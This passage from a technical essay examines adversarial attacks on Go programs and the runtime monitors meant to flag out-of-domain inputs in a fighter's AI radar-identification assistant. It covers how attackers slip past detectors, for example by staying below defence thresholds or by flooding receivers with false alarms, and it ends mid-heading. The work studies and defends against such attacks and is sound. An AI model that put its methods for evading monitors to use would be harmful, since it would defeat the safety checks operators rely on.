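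Both adversaries play Go badly and lose to human amateurs, so KataGo's record against strong players did not reveal its weakness against these adversaries. Human experts could also learn the ring attack and use it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer added examples of the ring attack to the training data, much as a supporter of the written domain would recommend. The improved networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against these networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and also built their own defence, in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve over nine rounds.

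| Version of KataGo | New attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on examples of the ring | A sacrifice of two stones that KataGo handles wrongly | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, same network | A retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more examples | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Another ring, from an adversary outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
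| After nine rounds of attack and defence | The last adversary from the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

With the defences, attacks took more computing power to find and worked less often when KataGo searched further ahead. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, gives a win rate of only 27% for the retrained ring attack when the December 2023 network examined 65,536 positions. But the adversary that won 81% of its games had used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, so defending still took far more of it than attacking.

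Tseng and colleagues also tried a different network architecture, a vision transformer, and it lost to ring attacks as well. KataGo's developer had earlier used hand-made positions to fix a known weakness in one complicated opening. The researchers left those positions out of the transformer's training, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the weakness apparently returned. A list of past failures therefore has to stay in the training data for every later model.

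The rings were very alike, which is the most awkward result for a written domain. A person can explain the attack in a sentence, and a novice can learn to defend against it. The networks were trained on many examples and still failed when the ring was larger or had a different group of stones inside it. A developer could correctly write "the enemy may use a ring attack" in the domain, collect the data that the row requires, and still end up with a model that resists only the rings in its training data.

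Earlier research on attacks against other learned models had the same problem. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes a cycle in which each defence counters a particular attack and researchers then find another attack that gets round it. The National Academies committee is a little more hopeful, expecting attacks on AI to evolve rapidly at first, as cyber attacks did in the early 2000s, and protection against whole strategies to follow.

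### From Go to air combat

A fighter pilot's enemy has a harder task than the Go researchers had. Wang and colleagues could play against an exact copy of KataGo as often as they liked. An enemy air force may see a cockpit assistant's behaviour only a few times, and only through its pilot's actions. But the ring attack also worked on Go programs that the adversary had never trained against, so an enemy might practise on its own assistant, or a captured one, and use what it finds against others. The Go results show that a system can perform excellently on average and still be easy to beat reliably, though they do not give a failure rate for aircraft.

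Air-combat agents have good records against people too. Reim reports that a learned agent beat an American F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights in August 2020. Five wins are weak evidence about unfamiliar opponents. An agent that loses 45% of its fights against such pilots would still win five in a row about one time in twenty. The pilot also had no chance to train against a copy of the agent for months, as an adversary in Go does. More simulation alone does not remove this concern, because KataGo had also played an enormous number of games, nearly all against itself.

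*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) comes closer to the physical world, with simulated attacks on a humanoid robot. Software agents took turns writing attacks on the robot's sensors and commands, and defences against them. The robot reached its goal in all 16 trials without an attack, but attacks stopped the undefended robot in 30 of 40 trials. With defences running against those successful attacks, it reached its goal in only 11 of 90 trials. In 30 further trials, the defended robot faced attacks that had failed against the undefended one, and it still failed 16 times, so some defences may themselves have done harm.

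The attackers also learned to stay within the defenders' limits. After a defence stopped crude false readings from the motion sensor, a later attack kept its false rotation rate below the defence's threshold. Another reported false progress towards the goal at a speed below the limit that the defence checked. An enemy who learns an assistant's written ranges could use them in the same way. If the domain assumes that a guidance radar transmits for at least five seconds before launch, a battery could routinely transmit for six seconds in peacetime and then for only three in war.

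### How long each part of the list lasts

Some parts of a threat can be listed years before a war, but others only after the enemy has used them.

| Part of the threat | Compared with the ranges and training data | When people can list it | How long the entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radar's band, antenna size and maximum power | Sets the outer limits of the ranges | Before a war | Years, until the enemy builds new hardware |
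| Pulses that a radar uses in peacetime | Inside and familiar | Before a war | Until the next software change |
| A reserve mode | Usually inside, but unfamiliar | After its first use | Until the enemy changes modes again |
| A decoy that copies a known radar | Inside and familiar, but misleading | Its type beforehand, but not which signals are false | As long as the enemy keeps using that type |
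| One force posing as another | Inside and familiar, but misleading | The general idea, but not its next form | Perhaps one mission |
| A new tactic | Usually inside, with unfamiliar timing or combinations | After an enemy or a red team finds it | Until someone finds a variant that works |

A single domain with a single approval date mixes entries that last for years with entries that may last a day. A supporter of the written domain could separate them by keeping the hardware limits in a long-lived document and putting the pulses and known tactics in a dated supplement with its own review period. If intelligence officers expect a radar to change every 60 days and updates take 30, the supplement could include a warning that its entry for that radar is likely to be wrong half the time. EASA's requirement that data be timely already supports this approach, although EASA had slower changes in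 mind. The supplement would resemble the separate threat description that supporters of physical limits want, and a red team could test it and add to it.

Faster updates do not help, however, against copied pulses or an operation like Bolo, because the library entry for the copied radar is already correct, as was what the North Vietnamese knew about F-105s. Recording the signal again would not fix the mistake, but an air force can warn its pilots that a familiar signal may be false and look for evidence from another sensor.

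## Can a monitor tell in flight that the assistant has left its domain?

An air force could manage with an incomplete list of enemy signals if software on the aircraft raised an alarm whenever the assistant met something outside its domain. EASA asks developers for such a runtime monitor, which should check both the range and the distribution of the inputs. Rule monitors check the range by comparing measured quantities with the ranges in the ODD, while statistical monitors check the distribution by scoring how much each input differs from the training data.

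Two rates measure how well either kind of monitor works. The detection rate is the share of out-of-domain inputs the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of in-domain inputs it flags. A monitor that flags every input has a perfect detection rate, so neither rate means much without the other.

### Checking measurements against written ranges

A rule monitor is a short list of comparisons. It raises an alarm if any parameter goes outside its lower or upper limit, or if the values break a written condition, such as a requirement that each pulse end before the next begins. Engineers can read such code line by line and test it at every limit. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) count this as a main advantage in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, because an authority can certify such a monitor.

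However, a rule monitor can check only what the aircraft measures. The aircraft can measure six of the eight parameters in the radar identifier's ODD as the signals arrive. The monitor cannot check the other two, which describe deception and tactics most directly. They are the number of decoys, which the aircraft cannot count without knowing which signals are false, and the time a guidance radar transmits before launch.

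Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe flight tests of a monitor that DLR built for a civil task. An air taxi must not land on people, so a neural network detects them in images from a camera that points straight down. In October 2022 the team flew the network on a drone with six rotors, over mannequins that took the place of people. Its ODD had four conditions:

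- The drone flies 20 to 50 metres above the ground, since people cover fewer pixels in images from higher up.
- Its speed is at most 10 metres a second, since faster flight can blur the images.
- The camera points within 10 degrees of vertical.
- The drone stays inside mapped areas of the airfield, where the background is fairly uniform.

A safety switch marked the network's detections as trustworthy only if the monitors raised no alarm. The team deliberately broke the written ranges on six of the twelve flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They recorded 6,993 images, picked 587 at random and labelled the mannequins in them by hand. Across the sample, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. In images from inside the ODD, 96% of its detections were correct, and it found 87% of the mannequins.

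This is good evidence that ranges written in advance can separate conditions in which a network works from those in which it does not. But the team chose the violations, and each one changed a quantity that the monitor measured. Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and the rule monitor would not flag those misses because conditions were within its ranges. The monitor calculated the drone's height from satellite navigation and a terrain map, so an enemy who sent false navigation signals could mislead it too. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot.

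### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

The unrecorded radar at 9 gigahertz passes every range check, so only a statistical monitor has a chance of catching it. Many such monitors use the numbers z₁, …, z_K that the model computes for the K radars on its list. A confidence score turns these into shares that add up to 1 and takes the largest:

c(x) = maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The monitor raises an alarm if c(x) is low. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, point out the weakness of this score, which is that networks can be highly confident about inputs from outside their training data. An energy score uses the same numbers differently:

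E(x) = −T ln Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Here T is a constant, usually 1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the energy is high. An invented example with three radars on the list shows the difference.

| Signal | Model's numbers | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded radar | 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | −8.0 |
| Unrecorded radar | 2, −5, −6 | 0.999 | −2.0 |

The unrecorded radar fits every entry on the list worse by the same amount. Confidence doesn't change, because it depends only on the gaps between the numbers, but energy rises by 6 because it depends on their overall level.

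A distance score can work directly on the measurements. The Mahalanobis distance of an input x from the training data is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average of the training data and the matrix S describes how the measurements vary together. Suppose a radar usually lengthens its pulses when it lengthens the interval between them, with a correlation of 0.9. A signal that is two standard deviations above average on both measurements has a distance of 2.1. A signal that is two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9. Separate ranges for the two measurements would treat these signals alike.

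DLR's drone also carried a statistical monitor, which measured the brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and amount of edges in each image. The team had chosen these four measures after interviewing experts on perception. For the last flight, they stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The first three measures hardly changed, so a monitor using only those would have missed the tape. The edge measure never rose above 0.01 in the blurred images and never fell below 0.1 in images from flights inside the ODD, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two sets.

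### Setting the threshold

A developer can set the alarm threshold much as Christensen and colleagues set theirs, by holding back some familiar recordings and choosing what share of them to reject. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) uses the 95th percentile of the scores for monitors in service. With 2,000 recordings, 100 would score above the threshold, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The method needs no examples of unfamiliar signals, so an air force can use it without recordings of the enemy's reserve modes. But it sets only the false-alarm rate. The detection rate depends on what the enemy transmits, and the developer can only estimate it with substitutes for those transmissions.

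Even the 5% holds only if familiar signals in service resemble the recordings used to set the threshold. A transmitter's signal can change slightly as it warms up, and two receivers can measure the same pulse differently. *BladeSEI*, by White, Jones and colleagues (2026), provides data on such variation. They recorded radar pulses from 12 software-defined radios on four receiver channels at once, repeated the session the next day, and varied the radios' temperature in another session. They made the dataset to help researchers recognise individual transmitters reliably, but a developer could also use it to test whether a monitor raises an alarm merely because a known transmitter has warmed up.

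### Three monitors on images of runways

Dario and colleagues, some of whom work at Thales, compared three monitors on the same task, in which a neural network has to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The rule monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against six ranges, such as a distance to the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll angle within 10 degrees. The image monitor uses the same four measures as DLR's and raises an alarm if any of them is extreme compared with the training images. The internal monitor checks numbers inside the network, just before its output, and raises an alarm if they fall outside the region typical of correct detections. Dario and colleagues would group confidence and energy scores with the internal monitor, because those scores also depend on the model and not only on the input.

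When the team wrote down the ODD, they found that only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset were inside it, and they removed the rest.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The network got 20.2% of the images wrong by the team's strict standard. The percentages below are derived from the team's results.

| Monitors in use | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted answers |
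|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Rule monitor | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image monitor | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal monitor | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The rule and image monitors did only slightly better than a monitor that rejected images at random, which would reject wrong and correct answers at the same rate. Dario and colleagues report that all three monitors together cut undetected errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but also rejected correct answers on 31.1% of all images. The error rate among the remaining answers therefore fell by only 2.5 percentage points. They conclude that such monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

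The comparison is a little unfair to the rule monitor, which is meant to enforce the ODD, not to predict errors. The team also kept its monitors simple to illustrate how they fit together, and better ones exist, at least for the internal numbers. Still, the effect on the pilot is the same whichever monitor cuts off the assistant's advice.

In a second experiment, the team degraded the images with fog, noise, brightness and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The rule monitor had nothing to detect, because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same. The image monitor rejected 99.8% of the images with even the weakest noise, including all but a handful of those the network had handled correctly. With medium frosted blur, the network failed on 38.6% of the images, and the image monitor caught only about one failure in six. With the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6%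 of the images, and the internal monitor caught only about one failure in seventeen. Each monitor therefore mostly misses some disturbances, and an enemy would look for them.

### Unfamiliar radars and unfamiliar ground

Research on radio signals is closer to the radar identifier's problem. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) separates recognising known transmitters from detecting unknown ones, including those that imitate others. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, of the defence company RTX's research centre, studied the second task for radio transmitters. They want a monitor to flag new frequency modes of a known transmitter as well as new transmitters, so their definition would cover a radar's reserve mode.

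Developers tune the settings of most detectors on examples of unfamiliar signals. On a public set of radio recordings, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi found that detectors tuned without such examples performed about as well as those tuned with real ones. This is encouraging for an air force, which can't get real examples. But they also note that results in earlier research depended heavily on which transmitters researchers treated as known or unknown. An enemy's next radar may be easy or hard to recognize as unfamiliar, and a developer can't tell which from an average over other transmitters.

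A receiver picks up pulses from many radars in one stream, so other software must sort them by emitter before a monitor can check whether a pulse train is familiar. In *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (2026), the best method reached an F1 score of 0.58 (1 would be perfect sorting) on a test with unknown emitters. Sorting errors could cause false alarms, if mixed pulses from two known radars look like a new one, or missed detections, if a new radar's pulses are scattered among known ones.

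*ELC* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a radar pulse classifier that estimates its own uncertainty and rejects its least certain answers. On synthetic pulses buried in noise with 100 times their power, rejection improved recall by up to 46%. That recall covers only the answers the classifier still gave, so a pilot would get better answers but fewer of them. Uncertainty is also easier to detect when the signal is very noisy than when it is clean but comes from a radar that nobody has recorded.

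*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reports that a network trained to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images taken from above was 96.8% accurate on the kinds of ground it had trained on, but 22.8% accurate on new ones. A network trained only on the backgrounds, with the vehicles blanked out, still named the right vehicle 75.6% of the time on the old ground, but only 6.9% of the time on the new. Shaya tested classifiers, not monitors, but the results suggest that a monitor may have to raise an alarm about unfamiliar ground even when the vehicle on it is familiar.

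Accuracy also depended on viewing angle, averaging 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. A rule monitor suits this problem because the aircraft can measure the angle, but it needs a separate range for each vehicle. When Shaya gave the network training images at a new angle for most vehicles but not for a few, the network recognised those few only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images at that angle for any vehicle. It misidentified most of them as vehicles it had images of at that angle. If a threat library behaves similarly, an update that covers most enemy radars could make the assistant worse at identifying the rest, while a monitor with a single range for all radars would treat the new conditions as covered.

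### What a detector adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how out-of-distribution detectors could contribute to one. It supports using these detectors, but finds that some researchers treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong in the cases that lead to an accident.

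An unfamiliar input can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained only in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar to the robot but makes no difference to avoiding collisions. Similarly, a fighter's monitor might raise an alarm about a newly installed weather radar at a civil airport. The alarm would be correct, since the radar is outside the training data, but useless to the pilot. Conversely, a model can fail on inputs that closely resemble its training data.

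Detectors work best on inputs that differ greatly from the training data and worst on inputs that closely resemble it. Hodge and colleagues describe a "feature gap", in which two objects mean different things but have similar measurable features. An enemy who builds decoys is trying to produce that gap. Hodge and colleagues found standard test sets mainly for images, and they warn that a detector's results depend heavily on which unfamiliar samples the testers choose.

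One review recommends that developers set a numerical requirement, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of a general demand for robustness. An air force would also need to set a time limit for detection, because a missile may be seconds away. Few of the reviewed studies report how long a detector takes, and even fewer report its worst case.

### Opponents who know about the monitor

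Most of these tests did not use inputs designed to avoid an alarm. Gursoy and Mansard went further with image classifiers, comparing 15 existing detectors with their own, TriScore, which combines an energy score with two measures of how easily the classifier's answer changes. They report the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%.

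On ordinary unfamiliar photographs, the best existing detector averaged 87% over four networks and TriScore averaged 83%. The researchers then tested the detectors on images altered to fool the classifier, with no attempt to fool the detectors. TriScore's average fell to between 62% and 72%, depending on the network, but was the highest of any detector on each one. To catch 95% of the altered images, it would also have flagged between 71% and 89% of the normal ones.

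Attackers who also took TriScore into account could get past it, and Gursoy and Mansard say their detector is not robust against them. Many images made to evade TriScore also got past several simpler detectors that the attackers had not targeted, so an air force could not rely on keeping its choice of detector secret.

Training against attacks helps somewhat. *RODEO* (2025) reports the same kind of measure for a detector of unusual images. On one set of photographs, a version without this training scored 93.1% normally and 0.0% under attack, when it rated practically every unusual image as more normal than every normal one. A version trained against attacks scored 87.4% normally and 70.2% under attack. On images of industrial defects, the trained version's score still fell from 61.5% to 14.9% under attack.

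*HALO* (2025) uses a simple example with two kinds of familiar data and some unfamiliar data to argue that making a classifier robust does not make its detector robust. To make the detector robust, the model also had to train on attacked examples of unfamiliar data. For radars, those examples would have to be synthetic, because the air force has no recordings of the signals it most wants to detect.

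These percentages can't be used to predict how well a monitor would work in a fighter. The attackers could change an image directly, while an enemy's signal has to travel through the air and the aircraft's receivers, and the enemy rarely finds out whether the monitor raised an alarm. However, an enemy can also accurately copy a familiar radar, which requires no knowledge of the monitor.

### The limit on detecting a copy

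Mathematics limits how well any monitor can detect imitation. Let P be the distribution of inputs from the genuine radar and Q the distribution of inputs from the decoy, with densities p and q. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Every monitor, however complicated, amounts to a region A of inputs for which it raises an alarm. Its detection rate is Q(A), the probability that the decoy's signal lands in that region, and its false-alarm rate is P(A). Then

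Q(A) − P(A) = ∫_A (q(x) − p(x)) dx ≤ ∫ max(q(x) − p(x), 0) dx

= ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx = TV(P, Q)

The first line holds because the integral on the right includes every point where q is larger than p and leaves out every point that would reduce the sum. The second holds because p and q both integrate to 1, so the places where q is larger and the places where p is larger contribute equally to the total difference.

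For any monitor using the same inputs, the detection rate therefore cannot exceed the false-alarm rate by more than the distance. If the distance is 0.1 and the monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate, it detects at most 15% of the decoy's signals. For a perfect copy the distance is 0, and the monitor flags the decoy exactly as often as it flags the real radar.

A distance of 0.1 does not require an extraordinary decoy. Suppose the monitor measures only radio frequency, and readings from the genuine radar follow a bell curve. A decoy with the same spread of readings, centred a quarter of a standard deviation away, is at a distance of 0.1. Even the best possible monitor with 5% false alarms then detects only about 8% of the decoy's signals, well below the 15% limit.

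A more elaborate score computed from the same readings cannot increase the distance, because its alarms still correspond to some region of the original inputs. But it can lose information. If a network discards the small details in which the decoy differs from the radar, the best performance possible for a monitor that uses only the network's internal numbers is lower than for one that uses the raw pulses.

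Taking more readings helps only if the copy is imperfect. Averaging 100 pulses from the decoy above makes the offset 2.5 standard deviations of the average, which raises the distance to 0.79 and the limit to 84%. At intervals of 800 microseconds, collecting 100 pulses takes less than a tenth of a second. The calculation assumes that the errors of the 100 readings are independent, but errors in the receiver's calibration would shift all of them together.

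### Why several sensors can do better

A second sensor gives the enemy something else to copy. Any alarm rule that uses only the first sensor can still be used with two, so adding a sensor cannot reduce the total variation distance. It can increase the distance even if neither sensor is useful alone.

Suppose a radar receiver and an infrared camera each report the direction of what they detect as one of 36 10-degree sectors. A real missile battery has a radar and a warm launcher in the same place, so the two sensors report the same sector. A decoy transmitter has no launcher, and the camera picks up an unrelated warm vehicle in a random sector. If real batteries and decoys are equally likely to be in any sector, each sensor's reports have the same distribution in both cases, and the distance for either sensor alone is 0. But the two reports always agree for a real battery and agree only one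 time in 36 for a decoy, so the distance for the pair is 1 − 1/36, or about 0.97.

Real sensors would do worse, since cloud can hide a launcher and both sensors make errors. The enemy can also park a warm vehicle next to the transmitter, which brings the distance back to 0 until the aircraft compares something else. Operation Bolo fits this pattern. The American fighters could not copy the shape of the F-105s, but the North Vietnamese pilots could check the shape only once they were close.

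The gain comes from comparing the sensors with one another. If each sensor had its own monitor and any monitor could raise the alarm, there would be more false alarms. Three independent monitors that each raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary signals would together raise one on 14%. Separate monitors would also miss the decoy in the direction example, because each report looks normal on its own.

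### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor with a high detection rate can produce mostly false alarms if out-of-domain signals are rare. As an illustration, suppose that a fighter receives 1,000 signals on a flight, of which 10 are out of domain, and that its monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 9.5 of the 10 on average, and 49.5 of the other 990. That makes 59 alarms, of which about 16% are real. In general, if a share π of signals is out of domain, D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

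πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

| Out-of-domain signals per 1,000 | Detection rate | Alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 51 | 2% |
| 10 | 95% | 59 | 16% |
| 10, all from a good copy | 15% | 51 | 3% |
| 250 | 95% | 275 | 86% |

All four rows assume a 5% false-alarm rate, and the third uses the limit for a copy at a distance of 0.1. Under the second row's assumptions, a pilot on a two-hour flight gets a false alarm about every two and a half minutes. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% without any loss of detection. The developer can reach 1% by moving the threshold to the 99th percentile, but then the monitor misses more of the signals it should catch.

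The enemy influences these numbers. Torens and colleagues mention that an attacker could deliberately cause false detections to deny people the use of a system. An enemy could do this to a radar monitor with cheap transmitters that send odd but harmless signals. Saving reserve modes for wartime has a slower effect. In peacetime the pilots fly in the conditions of the first row, where 98% of alarms are false, and Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust a system. On the first day of a war the enemy switches on its reserve modes and the fourth row applies. Most alarms are then real, but after years of mostly false alarms the pilots are used to ignoring them.

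## What the aircraft and the pilot can do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the pilot then has something better to do than follow the assistant's advice. In civil flying the pilot usually does, and EASA relies on this in its guidance. In combat every alternative may be dangerous, and the enemy may have set off the alarm to deprive the pilot of the assistant's help.

### What EASA expects

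EASA lists three means of dealing with inputs from outside the domain, and expects developers to need at least one of them:

1. The system detects that an input is outside the ODD or the OD.
2. If the input is outside the ODD, other functions in the AI/ML constituent continue to deliver the intended behaviour.
3. If the input is outside the OD, the whole system ensures safe operation.

In the third case, EASA accepts that the intended function "cannot be fulfilled" and asks instead for monitoring, alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

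The radar identifier's OD covers flights up to 15,000 metres, and its ODD allows up to a million pulses a second. If the fighter receives three million pulses a second at 6,000 metres, it is outside the ODD but inside the OD, so something other than the learned model must take over identifying radars. At 16,000 metres the fighter is outside the OD, and the assistant may stop as long as it alerts the pilot, who then follows a procedure.

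This scheme handles the unrecorded 9-gigahertz radar poorly. Both the ODD and the OD, as written, include it, so a statistical monitor may raise an alarm without triggering the second or third response. A developer could limit the ODD to recorded radars, but the constituent would then have to identify an unrecorded radar by other means, which conventional software can't do either. If the developer also excludes unrecorded radars from the OD, the assistant may stop whenever it encounters one, and the pilot's safety then depends entirely on the procedure.

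### No safe state under missile attack

When a runway camera fails, the crew can gain time to sort out the problem by climbing away and trying again, using other instruments or flying to another airport. A fighter pilot within range of a missile battery has no such option. If the pilot flies on, the battery may fire. Circling keeps the aircraft in range, and turning back abandons the mission and may lead past a second battery.

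Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set a less demanding standard in the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. They ask developers for a "minimum risk strategy" for operation outside the domain, which has to reduce the danger to a level that the people concerned accept. They wrote the guidance for autonomous systems, but this idea suits a cockpit assistant in combat better than a safe state does, because it still applies when every option is risky.

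Often the best strategy is to return to the domain. A robotic submarine that sinks too deep can rise again, but a self-driving car caught in extreme weather cannot change the weather. A fighter receiving too many radar pulses can, like the submarine, change its height, since descending puts distant radars below the horizon. But flying low brings it closer to the ground and within reach of guns, and an enemy who knows the pulse limit could flood the receivers to drive fighters down. If the problem is an unrecorded radar, the fighter can return to the domain only by leaving the radar's range, which is what the enemy wants.

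Another strategy is to hand the task to a person. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took about 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an automated car. Deciding is faster than regaining steady control. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), drivers took an average of 3.5 seconds to respond to a takeover request with a key press. The difference matters because a missile that averages 1,000 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 30 seconds.

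A fighter pilot is already at the controls and should not need 35 seconds to steer. But if the assistant had been keeping track of the radars, the slow part would be working out which ones are where. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that operators lose skills they rarely practise, and that handovers tend to come in the situations that need those skills most. Pilots would therefore need regular practice at identifying threats with the assistant switched off.

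### Four responses for the radar identifier

Suppose the model outputs the label "weather radar" and the monitor raises an alarm. The assistant could respond in four ways. The time each would take is estimated by judgement, not measured.

| Response | What the pilot sees | Cost in time | Cost in information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the assistant | "Identification unavailable" | High: the pilot starts from the raw display | Loses the model's answer, even if it is right |
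| Show the advice with a warning | "Weather radar, unfamiliar signal" | Moderate: the pilot must decide how far to trust it | Loses nothing, but may mislead |
| Use the threat library and fixed rules | A library match, or "unknown" | Low | Loses whatever the model does better than the library |
| List possible identities | "Weather radar or guidance radar" | Moderate, and more for a long list | Loses the single answer |

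If the assistant stops issuing warnings, the pilot needs a visible notice. Otherwise, the pilot can't tell whether the assistant has stopped or has found no threat, and may fly on because no warning came.

Whether the threat library helps depends on what set off the alarm. If the alarm went off because the receiver is at −50 °C, the library may still match a signal from a recorded radar. If it went off because nobody has recorded the radar, the library has no entry for it either, but can at least report it as unknown. A fixed rule could tell the pilot to evade all unknown radars, though an enemy could use cheap transmitters to trigger it.

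A list can change the pilot's decision. Suppose that evading a harmless radar costs the pilot 1 point, evading a real guidance radar costs 2, and flying on towards a guidance radar costs 10. If p is the probability that the radar guides missiles, evading is better when

2p + 1(1 − p) < 10p

Evading is the better choice when p, the probability that the signal comes from a guidance radar, is above 1/9, or about 11%. If the signal is 80% likely to come from a weather radar and 20% likely to come from a guidance radar, the pilot should evade, because the average loss is 1.2 points, compared with 2 for flying on. An assistant that shows only the most likely radar type would encourage the pilot to fly on.

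The model's confidence is an unreliable basis for the list because it can be high even for an unrecorded radar. Partial matches with the library are a better basis. The guidance radar that shortened its pulse interval still matched its entry's frequency and pulse length, so the assistant could show "possible guidance radar, unusual interval", which gives the pilot more information than "unknown". For unfamiliar signals, a short list like this is probably the best of the four responses. It doesn't help against a decoy that copies a known radar, because the decoy may not cause an alarm.

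### How people treat doubtful advice

The second response works only if pilots give the warning the right weight. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each one. Some pictures hid part of the aircraft. In most rounds, the cadets received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 young members of the public with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

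The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the public (11.7% and 11.4%). This is decent evidence that trained people respond to a simple warning even when they have only seconds to decide.

However, the warning didn't necessarily improve the cadets' decisions. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of how they had described the adviser. Cadets who discounted the less tested adviser therefore avoided some mistakes but also rejected some good advice. A monitor's warning would have the same effect if wrong identifications were no more likely to trigger it than right ones.

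The cadets resisted the AI's wrong advice better than the public did. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, they followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with AI advice. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. It is calculated from 516 rounds, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice.

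The cadets were not pilots and were not under fire. The label also described the adviser in general, while a monitor's alarm concerns one signal. An experiment closer to combat would put pilots in a simulator, withdraw the assistant's advice partway through an engagement, and measure how long the pilots take to choose a safe route.

Adding an explanation to the warning may not help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. The explanations did not make the human-AI team more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. The effect of time pressure is also unclear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, reports that some experiments found people rely more on automation when short of time,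 while others found they rely on it less.

Preparation before the flight looks more promising. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people do a fast-paced surveillance task with an AI partner. Beforehand, one group read documentation about the AI, another trained with it, and a third had no preparation. The most valuable information was how the AI made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than the person. People who had trained with the AI worked out much of this for themselves and were more willing to experiment, but reported a weaker understanding of its internal processes. The researchers recommend combining the two methods. Pilots could read which kinds of signal confuse the radar identifier, then fly simulated missions in which those signals make it fail.

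### Alarms that come and go

The assistant may also switch on and off every few seconds, making its advice appear and disappear, if the pulse density varies around the limit of a million pulses a second. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a way to trace the effects. The method is to draw the person and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, then examine how each exchange of information between the loops could fail.

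Their invented example is an AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. Near the edge of its domain, its performance may decline, and small changes in the data may keep changing the order. The controller may not understand a recommendation in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start ignoring the AI or accepting its recommendations without understanding them. A pilot could react to a flickering radar identifier in the same two ways. The example is a design exercise and doesn't measure how common these failures are.

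Hawkins and colleagues suggest keeping the system marked as outside its domain for a minimum time. For example, the monitor could raise the alarm above a million pulses a second and clear it only after the pulse density has stayed below 800,000 a second for ten seconds. This stops the flickering, but an enemy could exploit the delay. If a 0.1-second burst sets off the alarm, a transmitter that sends one every ten seconds keeps the assistant unavailable while transmitting only 1% of the time.

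### Alarms that hostile signals cause

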